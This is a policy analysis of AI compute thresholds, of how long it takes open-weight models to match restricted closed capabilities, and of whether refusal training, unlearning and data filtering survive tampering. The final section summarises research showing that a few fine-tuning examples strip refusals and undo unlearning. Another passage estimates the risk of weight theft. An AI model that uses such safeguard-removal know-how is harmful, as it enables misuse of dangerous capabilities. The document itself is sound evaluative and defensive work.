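Forecasts of how many models will exceed a compute threshold differ widely. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives a range of 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues projected the count for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their intervals ran from 25 models to 2,007. Part of the difficulty is deciding what to count, since a developer may release a dozen variants of one underlying model.

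Raising the threshold helps only temporarily. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) dates the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP to February 2025, when xAI released Grok-3. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one, and over 200 by the start of 2030. About as many models were above 10²⁵ FLOP in mid-2025 as are projected to be above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027. The two counts cover slightly different sets of models, but together they suggest that raising the threshold tenfold delays the problem by about 18 months. Training compute grows 4.5× a year, which also amounts to a tenfold increase in about 18 months.

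A regulator therefore has to lower the threshold by a factor of *g* each year to keep covering a particular capability, but raise it by a factor of 4 to 5 each year to keep the number of covered models roughly constant. If *g* is 10, the thresholds these goals require are about 45 times further apart after one year, so no single threshold can serve both for long.

### The dispute over revising the EU's number

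Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, and gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of what might make this necessary. The Commission can do so through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that does not reopen the Act itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that there is no automatic formula for the change. The Act also does not specify whether the number should go up or down. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower it, while more efficient hardware is mostly a reason to raise it, because smaller developers can then afford larger training runs.

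Most of the pressure has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to lighten the burden on their own companies. The French developer Mistral had two models on Epoch AI's list. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, along with a way for providers to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025.

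Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They thought it should cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, about as many as a regulator could examine properly, and that 10²⁵ covered too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Since training compute roughly doubles every six months, each review would have to allow for the next doubling. Training runs take two to six months, so they suggested publishing the expected range in advance to keep developers from coming under new duties partway through a run.

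Another option they describe is to tie the threshold to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its size. The threshold would then rise by itself, but this has a cost in warning time that the formula makes visible. If the threshold rises by a factor *h* each year while the compute needed falls by a factor *g*, the two meet after

*t* = ln(*C*₀/*T*) / ln(*gh*) years.

If *h* is 4.5, a moving threshold would cover a capability that first appears in the largest model for about 11 months when *g* is 3 and about 7 months when *g* is 10. A fixed threshold starting from the same place would cover it for 25 and 12 months, respectively. Erben and colleagues mention that a moving threshold may miss efficiency gains, and that laboratories might time their disclosures to influence it.

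The Commission has been slow to update the compute threshold. An internal note from early February 2026 listed a review of it among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would pass the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. The EU amended the Act in May 2026, but the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes those changes as a response to problems such as missing technical standards. In September 2026, Ansari's *Beyond Training* still listed the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP as in force.

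Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. A provider whose mediocre model is just above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold faces these powers by default, while the provider of a better model just below it faces the strictest rules only if the Commission designates that model.

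### Thresholds in the United States

American policymakers have generally set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above that size. It set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, to cover narrow models that can be dangerous at small scale. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with its own compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recounts.

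California's SB 53 became law in 2025. It covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, requires them to publish information and report incidents, forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and carries penalties of up to $1 million. Starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definition of a frontier model, but the legislature would have to make any change. The EU can in principle change its threshold more easily, but has not yet done so.

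The higher American threshold exempts more companies but gives less warning. Suppose a capability first appears in one of today's leading models, trained with roughly 10²⁷ FLOP. If the compute needed to reach it falls 10× a year, it will stay above California's threshold for 12 months and the EU's for 24. At 3× a year, it will stay above them for 25 and 50 months. Even so, the louder objection has come from smaller companies. David Sacks also argued that the cost of complying with a federal threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP might give better-funded laboratories an edge, EconoTimes reports.

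### What training compute leaves out

The formula assumes that a model's capability depends on the compute used to train it. But developers can shift some of that compute from training to answering, either by having the model reason at length or by generating many answers and using software to pick the best. Ansari's *Beyond Training* gives the hypothetical example of a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can reason and sample at length. Even a tenfold saving would close the gap between 10²⁶ and the EU's threshold at once. None of the regimes Ansari compares attaches any duty to inference.

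Estimates of *g* that include post-training already contain part of this gain, so a planner who uses 10× a year should adjust only for inference beyond what such models normally use. Long inference is also expensive on every run, which limits how many people can use the capability or how many copies they can run, at least until prices fall.

Erben and colleagues count inference that forms part of training, such as a model practising against itself, but leave other inference out of their proposed threshold because it happens downstream of the developers whom the rules address. This reason is weak, because OpenAI itself trained o1, a model the paper mentions, to reason at length and sold it in that form.

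Compute thresholds can also leave a gap when developers reuse existing models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, examines whether compute spent on fine-tuning counts towards the legal totals. In the EU it probably does, because a recital to the AI Act, which helps courts interpret it, includes all work to enhance a model before deployment, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The American executive order did not address the question. SB 1047 would have treated a covered model as a new one if a developer fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

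Counting fine-tuning compute correctly makes only a limited difference, because there is usually so little of it. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pre-training compute, and the highest share they knew of for a large model was 14%. Yet they cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore perform like one trained with 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while its official total barely changed.

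The compute behind synthetic data is even harder to count. A developer may have a stronger model write ten answers and keep the best one for training. It is unclear whether to count the compute for one answer or for all ten, or whether to add a share of the compute used to train the stronger model. The same data can later train other models. Erben and colleagues would treat generating the data as a separate process and leave it out, although the recital lists it among the activities that count. Their choice is practical, but it means that a model can gain a capability through distillation and stay below the threshold, because most of the compute behind that capability is attributed to someone else.

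Erben and colleagues write that if developers stopped training larger models and instead kept improving existing ones with little extra compute, a threshold would no longer work as a preventive tool. They add that lowering it would cover many more models without reliably identifying the dangerous ones. In 2025 they saw no sign of such a shift, but the previous section noted that capabilities improved that year without much growth in training compute, which looks like such a sign.

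A developer could also spread a large training run over many small clusters to avoid notice. Rahman considers this feasible, though increasingly costly at scale, and recommends countermeasures including chip tracking and protection for whistleblowers. The legal duties still apply to such a run, so this differs from erosion. Detection is weak in general. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing two separate estimates of a model's compute and investigating any model that performs suspiciously well for its declared total. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the European Commission could rarely inspect the hardware without help from other governments.

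### Whether a first filter is enough

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote the fullest defence of compute thresholds. They accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, but argue that regulators need a way to decide which models to examine before those models exist. Developers can estimate training compute in advance, cloud providers can in principle confirm it, and a threshold leaves out small developers because they cannot afford much compute. Tests of dangerous capabilities are more informative, but nobody can run them on a model before it is trained.

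Heim and Koessler therefore want the threshold to serve as an initial filter. A developer whose model crosses it should have to notify the authorities and evaluate the model, and the results should determine which safeguards the model needs. They accept precautions based on compute alone if the developer can drop them once they prove unnecessary. They also expect regulators to update the threshold. Regulators may have reason to lower it as algorithms improve, or to raise it if evidence shows that the covered models are harmless or if society has learned to cope with them.

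In a 2024 critique of compute thresholds, the AI researcher Sara Hooker argued that smaller models often outperform larger ones, that neither 10²⁵ nor 10²⁶ has a clear scientific basis, that the laws leave open technical questions about measurement, and that fixed numbers go out of date. Heim and Koessler reply that she misdescribes what the laws use thresholds for. That is a fair answer to the complaint that compute measures risk badly, since a filter can tolerate many false alarms if an evaluation follows, but it is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, which don't go on to an evaluation.

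Erben and colleagues answer Hooker point by point, with mixed success. Their strongest answer is on measurement. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of active parameters (the weights a model uses at each step) times the number of units of text in the training data. For Llama 3.1-405B this gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, against 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation. That difference of about 6% matters little when proposed thresholds differ by a factor of ten. The objection that thresholds are arbitrary is also weaker if the aim is to cover the top 10 to 20 models, although somebody still has to choose that number.

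Their reply about better data is less convincing. They say regulators should adjust the threshold to reflect such improvements, which would mean lowering it, but they recommend raising it. They also say continuous reassessment would keep thresholds from becoming outdated, but that works only if the regulator acts on it, and the EU's threshold dates from 2023. Heim and Koessler thought the link between compute and risk might shift gradually. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a capability that now takes ten times the threshold would no longer be covered after twelve months, which is less time than the Commission has already spent considering a revision.

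Dean Ball, an American policy writer, objected to thresholds for a different reason in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. He contrasted them with American banking law, which regulates banks more strictly as they grow. Banks want to grow anyway, but AI companies already want to cut compute because it costs money, and a threshold gives them one more reason to do so. Ball pointed to a technique from Sakana AI that merges existing open models into a better one with very little computation.

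This prediction has not held up for the leading laboratories, which have put their efficiency gains into larger models. The biggest training runs have grown from about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 to roughly 10²⁷. Ball has a stronger case for the companies trailing them, as DeepSeek-V3 illustrates.

Ball also argued that regulators have two bad options. If they raise the threshold along with the frontier, it covers only the largest firms, which already test their models, while smaller firms soon reach the same capabilities without being regulated. If they leave it fixed, it eventually covers much of the industry. He would stop using thresholds to trigger regulation, keep at most a reporting duty at the frontier, and rely on existing law and better testing standards.

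Heim and Koessler say that thresholds need updating but not in which direction, so they leave this dilemma unresolved. Erben and colleagues would have the threshold follow the frontier, accept that capabilities will spread to smaller models, and rely on the Commission to designate the dangerous ones individually. This division of labour is coherent, and it answers Ball as far as the law is concerned. But the Commission can judge a small model's capabilities only once the model exists, so it loses the advance notice that was the main argument for using compute. It also needs staff to find such models. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) described the Commission as under-resourced for this work, and the internal note that made the threshold review a priority for 2026 listed the criteria for systemic risk among the tasks that could wait.

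## Estimating when a restricted capability becomes downloadable

If regulators discover a dangerous model only after someone has trained it, its developer may still be able to control how people use it. While the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can screen requests and answers, ban accounts, tighten filters when users find new ways around them, or withdraw the model. These controls are part of the developer's service, so they don't apply to someone who runs a copy of the weights on their own computer. Refusals trained into the weights remain in the copy, but users can often remove them with further training.

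A developer can keep its own weights secret and still lose the benefit if another developer publishes a model with similar abilities. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) recounts that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release. The model could build complete attacks on software by itself, and Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders. Around the end of August, the Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that this model was also strong at building such attacks. Anthropic could still monitor and ban its own customers, but attackers could now download GLM-5.3 instead.

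The quantity to estimate is therefore the open-weight lag, the time from a capability's first appearance in a closed model to its first appearance in an open-weight one.

### Measuring the lag

Take an open-weight model whose weights came out on day *D*, and find the first day *T* on which any closed model had scored at least as well. The lag at release is

*L* = *D* − *T*.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between closed and open models for major releases since May 2024, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that keeps scores comparable over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on 4 November 2026 and matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day and drops when somebody publishes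 a stronger open model, so figures taken on release days show it at its lowest.

Epoch AI measures how far open models lag behind the best closed models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag at three months, or about 7 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, repeated the measurement in May for the period since January and found a lag of four months, or 8 points.

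The estimated lag is longer for hacking skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) compares GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on a cyber version of the index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers GLM-5.2, a model from June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack from start to finish, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier.

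A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks measured the time between a closed model first crossing a score and an open model crossing the same score. The scores were usually spaced 5 percentage points apart. The lag was four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those whose owners keep the questions private.

| Measurement | Skills tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
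| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | 9 public tests | 4–6 months |
| Same analysis | 8 private tests | 8–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | 2 months at release, 3 a month later |

### Why the figures disagree

Most of the spread comes from what the tests measure. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by Britain's AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a much wider gap in hacking. The testers gave models 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The best closed models were able to run any code they chose on an average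 of 20 of the 41, while Kimi K3 never managed it. Lags may be shortest in coding because, as the newsletter Interconnects AI notes, public code is plentiful and software can check a model's answers automatically. Planners should use a lag measured for the specific skill where one exists.

Public tests also make the lag look shorter if open developers tune their models to benchmarks more than closed developers do. Private tests have faults that can make it look longer. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and the hosted versions sometimes perform slightly worse than the originals. OpenAI had access to part of one private mathematics test, which could have made closed models seem to reach a given level earlier than they did. The true lag for general skills probably lies between the public and private estimates, and closer to the private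 ones for work unlike any benchmark.

Estimates of how far a single model lags depend on the tests used. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used Artificial Analysis scores and found DeepSeek-V3 9.8 months behind in December 2024, the widest gap on record. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) ran a different set of tests and judged that the same model had matched GPT-4o, which was then seven and a half months old.

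Studies also disagree on whether the gap is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis divide the field's history into three eras and find that open models take half as long in each new era to match its first closed model. In the latest era, Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. AISI also found that the gap in hacking has narrowed, from 6–10 months through most of 2025. But the analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and has grown since. The SemiAnalysis trend rests on only three data points, which would change with a different choice of first model. It seems safer to assume a constant lag with a wide range than to extrapolate either trend.

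All these measurements also leave out capabilities that no open model has reached yet, because they record how old a closed capability was when an open model reached it. If some of the missing capabilities take unusually long to reach, the published averages are too low for forecasting.

### Closed models that nobody outside has used

Developers finish models well before they release them, but the measured lag starts only on the day of public release. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They assume that Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5 to the public. GLM-5.3 appeared more than six months after that assumed finish date, but less than five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Raschka also warns that laboratories may have reached the scores in his chart earlier with private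 models.

The real gap between the best closed model and the best open one is therefore larger than any of the figures in the table. The larger gap gives the developer longer to prepare, but it doesn't delay the date on which a capability becomes downloadable. Outsiders benefit from the extra time only if the developer tells them what the model can do. The ordinary lag is the right one to add when forecasting from public announcements.

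### What sets the lag

Open-weight developers mostly train their own models, with far less computing power than the leading companies. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. He doubts that such developers can out-innovate the leaders, who can afford more experiments and pay more for researchers.

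Copying methods is easier. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, although DeepMind had published limited information, and several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. A developer that learned the full method on release day would still have to train the model, which Ho supposes might take three months. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro about two months after Fable 5.1, so it had probably made substantial progress before it could have seen Fable 5.1.

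Distillation shortens the last part of the delay before a restricted capability becomes downloadable. It takes surprisingly little text. Ho reports that about 4 billion tokens (units of text) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Distilled models are less capable than the original, especially when they are small. On GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters (weights) scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Ho guesses from patchy evidence that distillation makes up for a good part of a tenfold shortage of compute, but not all of it.

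There is now a political dispute over how much of China's AI progress distillation explains. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 said that models distilled without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, and pointed to the hacking skills of GLM-5.1. In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, in an advisory of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in November that an unnamed US official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

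The case of Kimi K3 shows how hard the question is for outsiders to settle. The head of the White House science office accused Moonshot of distilling it from Fable 5 but offered no public proof, according to the blogger ignacyr in *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*. Moonshot answered that the two releases were 37 days apart, too short a time to train a leading model. That is a good reply to the idea that Moonshot built the whole model from Claude's answers, but a weaker one if Moonshot already had a strong model and used those answers to finish it. The investment firm Sequoia Capital takes roughly this latter view of Chinese laboratories in general. Its *America's Open-Model Paradox* says they have good researchers and strong models of their own, and argues that distillation cuts the cost of the final step to near the frontier.

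A rough calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose distillation is worth a factor *k* in training compute. A developer that loses it falls behind by

ln *k* / ln(*gh*) years,

where *g* is the yearly rate of algorithmic progress and *h* the yearly growth in the compute it uses. With *k* = 3 and *h* = 4.5, the delay is about five months if *g* is 3 and three and a half if *g* is 10. The choice of *k* is a guess based on Ho's, and the higher value of *g* already includes some distillation. Still, the result suggests that stopping distillation completely might double the present lag on general skills, and would not make it last for years.

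Theft of a model's weights could end a restriction before open developers catch up, but no case had been publicly confirmed by December 2025, so there is no past rate from which to estimate the risk. File size offers limited protection, because 1.4 terabytes takes about three hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection unless the developer caps outgoing traffic. If the chance of theft were 5% a year, the chance of it happening during a six-month lag before open developers catch up would be about 2.5%. At 20% a year, it would be about 11%. These rates are illustrative, but the risk grows with the lag, so theft matters most for capabilities that open developers are slow to match. A thief, particularly a government, might also keep the file secret, in which case the restriction would fail only against that thief.

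### The hardware needed to run an open model

Downloading a model is free, but running it takes a lot of memory. A model with *N* parameters stored at *b* bits each fills

*N* × *b* / 8 bytes.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Shen (2026) in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. Storing them takes 2,800 gigabytes at 8 bits each, or 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits, a common form of compression that loses some accuracy. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the compressed parameters alone need at least 18 of them. The text the model is processing takes up more memory.

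Smaller models can be dangerous too. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a news report, puts GLM-5.3 at 320 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up 160 gigabytes, which three H100s can hold with some room left over. A standard server with eight H100s could run the model at 8 bits. A consumer graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold at most 64 billion parameters at 4 bits.

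Few individuals own such servers, but many can rent one or pay a hosting company for each request. AISI estimated that one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, compared with about $85 with comparable closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page includes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

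Renting hardware leaves a record, and a hosting company can refuse a customer. Those barriers last until the capability fits on home hardware. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year. A planner worried about lone individuals should allow up to about a year, and one worried about criminal groups or companies should use the shorter open-weight lag.

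### A worked forecast

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which could build complete software attacks without human help. Epoch AI's latest general estimate of how far downloadable models lagged behind was then three months, which gives a date of 7 July 2026 for a downloadable equivalent. AISI's internal measurements of the lag in hacking in 2025 were six to ten months, which gives 7 October 2026 to 7 February 2027. A careful forecaster would have used the whole range, from July to February, and put most weight on October to February because AISI measured hacking specifically.

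Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If that release counts as the arrival of the capability, the lag was about 4.7 months. This fell within the broad range, but the range based on hacking alone was more than a month too late. One likely reason is that Z.ai had specifically trained the model, through practice, to find security flaws. A lag averaged over past models cannot account for a developer who targets one capability.

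Whether the release should count is debatable. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has defended restricting such models, so it has an interest in the finding. Barry's index rates GLM-5.3 less favorably. If his lag of six to seven months is counted back from the end of August, the model had only matched the closed frontier of about February, before Mythos Preview. In that case, the capability was not yet downloadable, and the later range might still prove right.

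For a new capability of this kind, open-weight models can reasonably be expected to match closed ones in four to ten months, with six as the central estimate. One example is the 32-step attack on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In the assessment that UK AISI and CAISI first released on 23 July 2026, the best closed models completed the attack in six or seven of ten attempts and Kimi K3 in one. Counting from that date, an open-weight model should complete it in six of ten attempts between late November 2026 and late May 2027, most likely around January. The date could be earlier because the closed models had reached that level some time before the assessment came out.

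### What would lengthen the lag

The lag between closed and open models can grow in two ways. Closed developers can pull ahead, either because export controls leave Chinese companies short of chips or because AI speeds up the leaders' own research. They then reach each capability sooner, which gives defenders with access to the closed models more time to prepare, but the open version need not arrive any later. Delaying the open version requires slowing down the open developers or persuading them not to publish.

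Persuading one developer to stop releasing open-weight models does little, since the date depends on the fastest publisher. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that the five most used models in July on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all open-weight and came from five different Chinese companies. If every Chinese developer stopped, Raschka's figures suggest that open models' lag behind the closed frontier would grow from about three months to about six, or somewhat more if American open developers currently learn from Chinese releases. On 3 December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, while Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

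Ho describes Meta and Alibaba moving towards closed models, and Baidu moving towards open ones after DeepSeek's success. Because these are business decisions, they can change the lag faster than any technical trend, and forecasters should redo their estimates when a leading publisher announces a new release policy.

Developers can also hold weights back for a fixed time. Z.ai used its two weeks to test GLM-5.3 with selected security partners, then released it under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. Such a hold lengthens the lag only by its own duration, or by less if a competitor publishes first. Governments have done little to require longer holds. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking skills of new models reportedly did not cover open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

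Closed developers can try to slow rivals by denying them model outputs to train on. They can look for accounts that collect answers in bulk, or sell their strongest models only to customers they know. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in this second way, but it put Fable 5 on general sale two months later, and GLM-5.3 appeared about two months after that. Restricting access for longer might have delayed rivals further, but Anthropic would have given up revenue that pays for its next model.

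## Checking whether built-in safeguards survive release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any remaining protection has to be in the weights. To put it there, the developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, train it again to remove dangerous knowledge it has already learned (usually called unlearning), or keep dangerous material out of its training data. Anyone with the weights can train or edit the model further, and a safeguard's tamper resistance is how much of this it survives.

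Researchers measure tampering in examples, tokens or steps. In each step, the training software shows the model a batch of examples and adjusts the weights once, so

tokens = steps × examples per step × tokens per example.

### Trained refusal

Developers teach refusal late in training, after the model has learned most of what it will know. This changes how the model responds to a dangerous request but leaves the knowledge needed to answer it in place. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), describe fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath. Further training therefore only has to change the wrapper to remove the refusals.

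Fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training with very little data, time or money. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues that did this with ten examples for less than $0.20. It also cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken refusals, so it can happen by accident.

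Only one person has to remove a model's safeguards for others to be able to use the altered version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Users with no technical skill can download these models, so the average user's skill is a poor guide to how long refusals will hold. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that larger models gain more dangerous capability when they lose their safeguards.

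Researchers have tried to make safety training harder to undo. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, sorted fifteen such defences into two strategies. Some try to stop an attacker's training from making progress. Others let it proceed but arrange for the model to lose its general abilities along the way, which leaves the attacker with a willing but useless model. Several of the defences rehearse an attack during training. The developer minimises

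*L*(θ) = *L*ₐ(θ) + λ*R*(θ′),

where θ stands for the weights, *L*ₐ is low when the model is safe and useful, θ′ is what the weights become after a simulated attack, *R* penalises a bad result at that point, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The simulation runs for a fixed number of steps, in some cases only one. The developer has to choose that number before release, while a real attacker can train for as long as it takes.

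Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the defences on four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ran the same attack at three settings, each time making three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Even a small increase would count towards that result, but the average increase was 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1 8B at the strongest setting, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of an undefended one. One defence kept harmfulness low throughout on one model, and in several runs the model became less capable as it became more harmful. But the attack was not tailored to the weaknesses of each defence, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

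*Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes leaving most of the weights open to modification while locking a small safety-critical part, for instance by encrypting it. Its tests exclude attackers who delete, bypass, replace or retrain the locked part, on the ground that this takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. That may well be true, but again only one group has to do it, and it can then share the result. Casper and colleagues also note that when developers keep a small part of a model private, attackers have easily reconstructed it, at least for small models.

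### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning is meant to damage the knowledge itself. In circuit breaking, one of the stronger methods, the developer shows the model dangerous text and trains it until its internal activity no longer resembles what that text used to produce. (The activity is a vector, or list of numbers, and training pushes the new vector to a right angle with the old one.) The developer also keeps the model's activity on harmless text steady. The model then does badly on questions about the dangerous topic even when it doesn't refuse to answer.

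Unlearning appears to hide most of the knowledge without erasing it. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) say in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that fewer than 100 examples can reverse such techniques. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking quickly stopped working when they trained a model on general text unrelated to biology, the subject they had tried to remove. A company adapting a model to its own business could therefore disable the safeguard accidentally.

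Inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but Casper and colleagues find that the best methods last several hundred training steps when other teams test them. Part of the difference is in the units, since 300 steps at 16 examples per step use 4,800 examples. The rest is probably because the results are sensitive to the test setup. Zloczower and colleagues describe a re-examination of two well-known defences in which changes such as a new random seed or different training software overturned the original conclusions. Regulators should therefore give little weight to figures that only a defence's inventors have produced. Methods that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent in general.

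### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch to test whether keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model works better. They chose weapons-related biology and measured the models' knowledge of it with questions on harmless topics that stand in for the dangerous ones.

Their filter began with a keyword search. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of the listed terms and were kept without further checks. A small language model, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, could then classify the rest as ones to keep or remove. This second step used 0.83% as much compute as training the main model. For the most strictly filtered model, the researchers skipped this step and removed every document the keyword search had flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. They filtered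 another model the same way in the main stage but used both steps in the final stage, which removed 5.0% of the documents in that stage.

The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training them took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, about 1/440 of the EU's compute threshold.

Multiple-choice tests can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original question set, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version of the test, the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, while their general abilities barely changed.

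The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject, in about 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by unlearning, and training on unrelated text gave them none of the missing knowledge. Filtered models have to learn the missing facts from scratch, whereas a little training can recover facts that a model learned and was then trained to suppress.

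The attack was still cheap in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more, and they expect good training material to be harder to obtain than computing power. The harmless research dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. The researchers suggest an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help, but nobody knows how much data an attacker would need.

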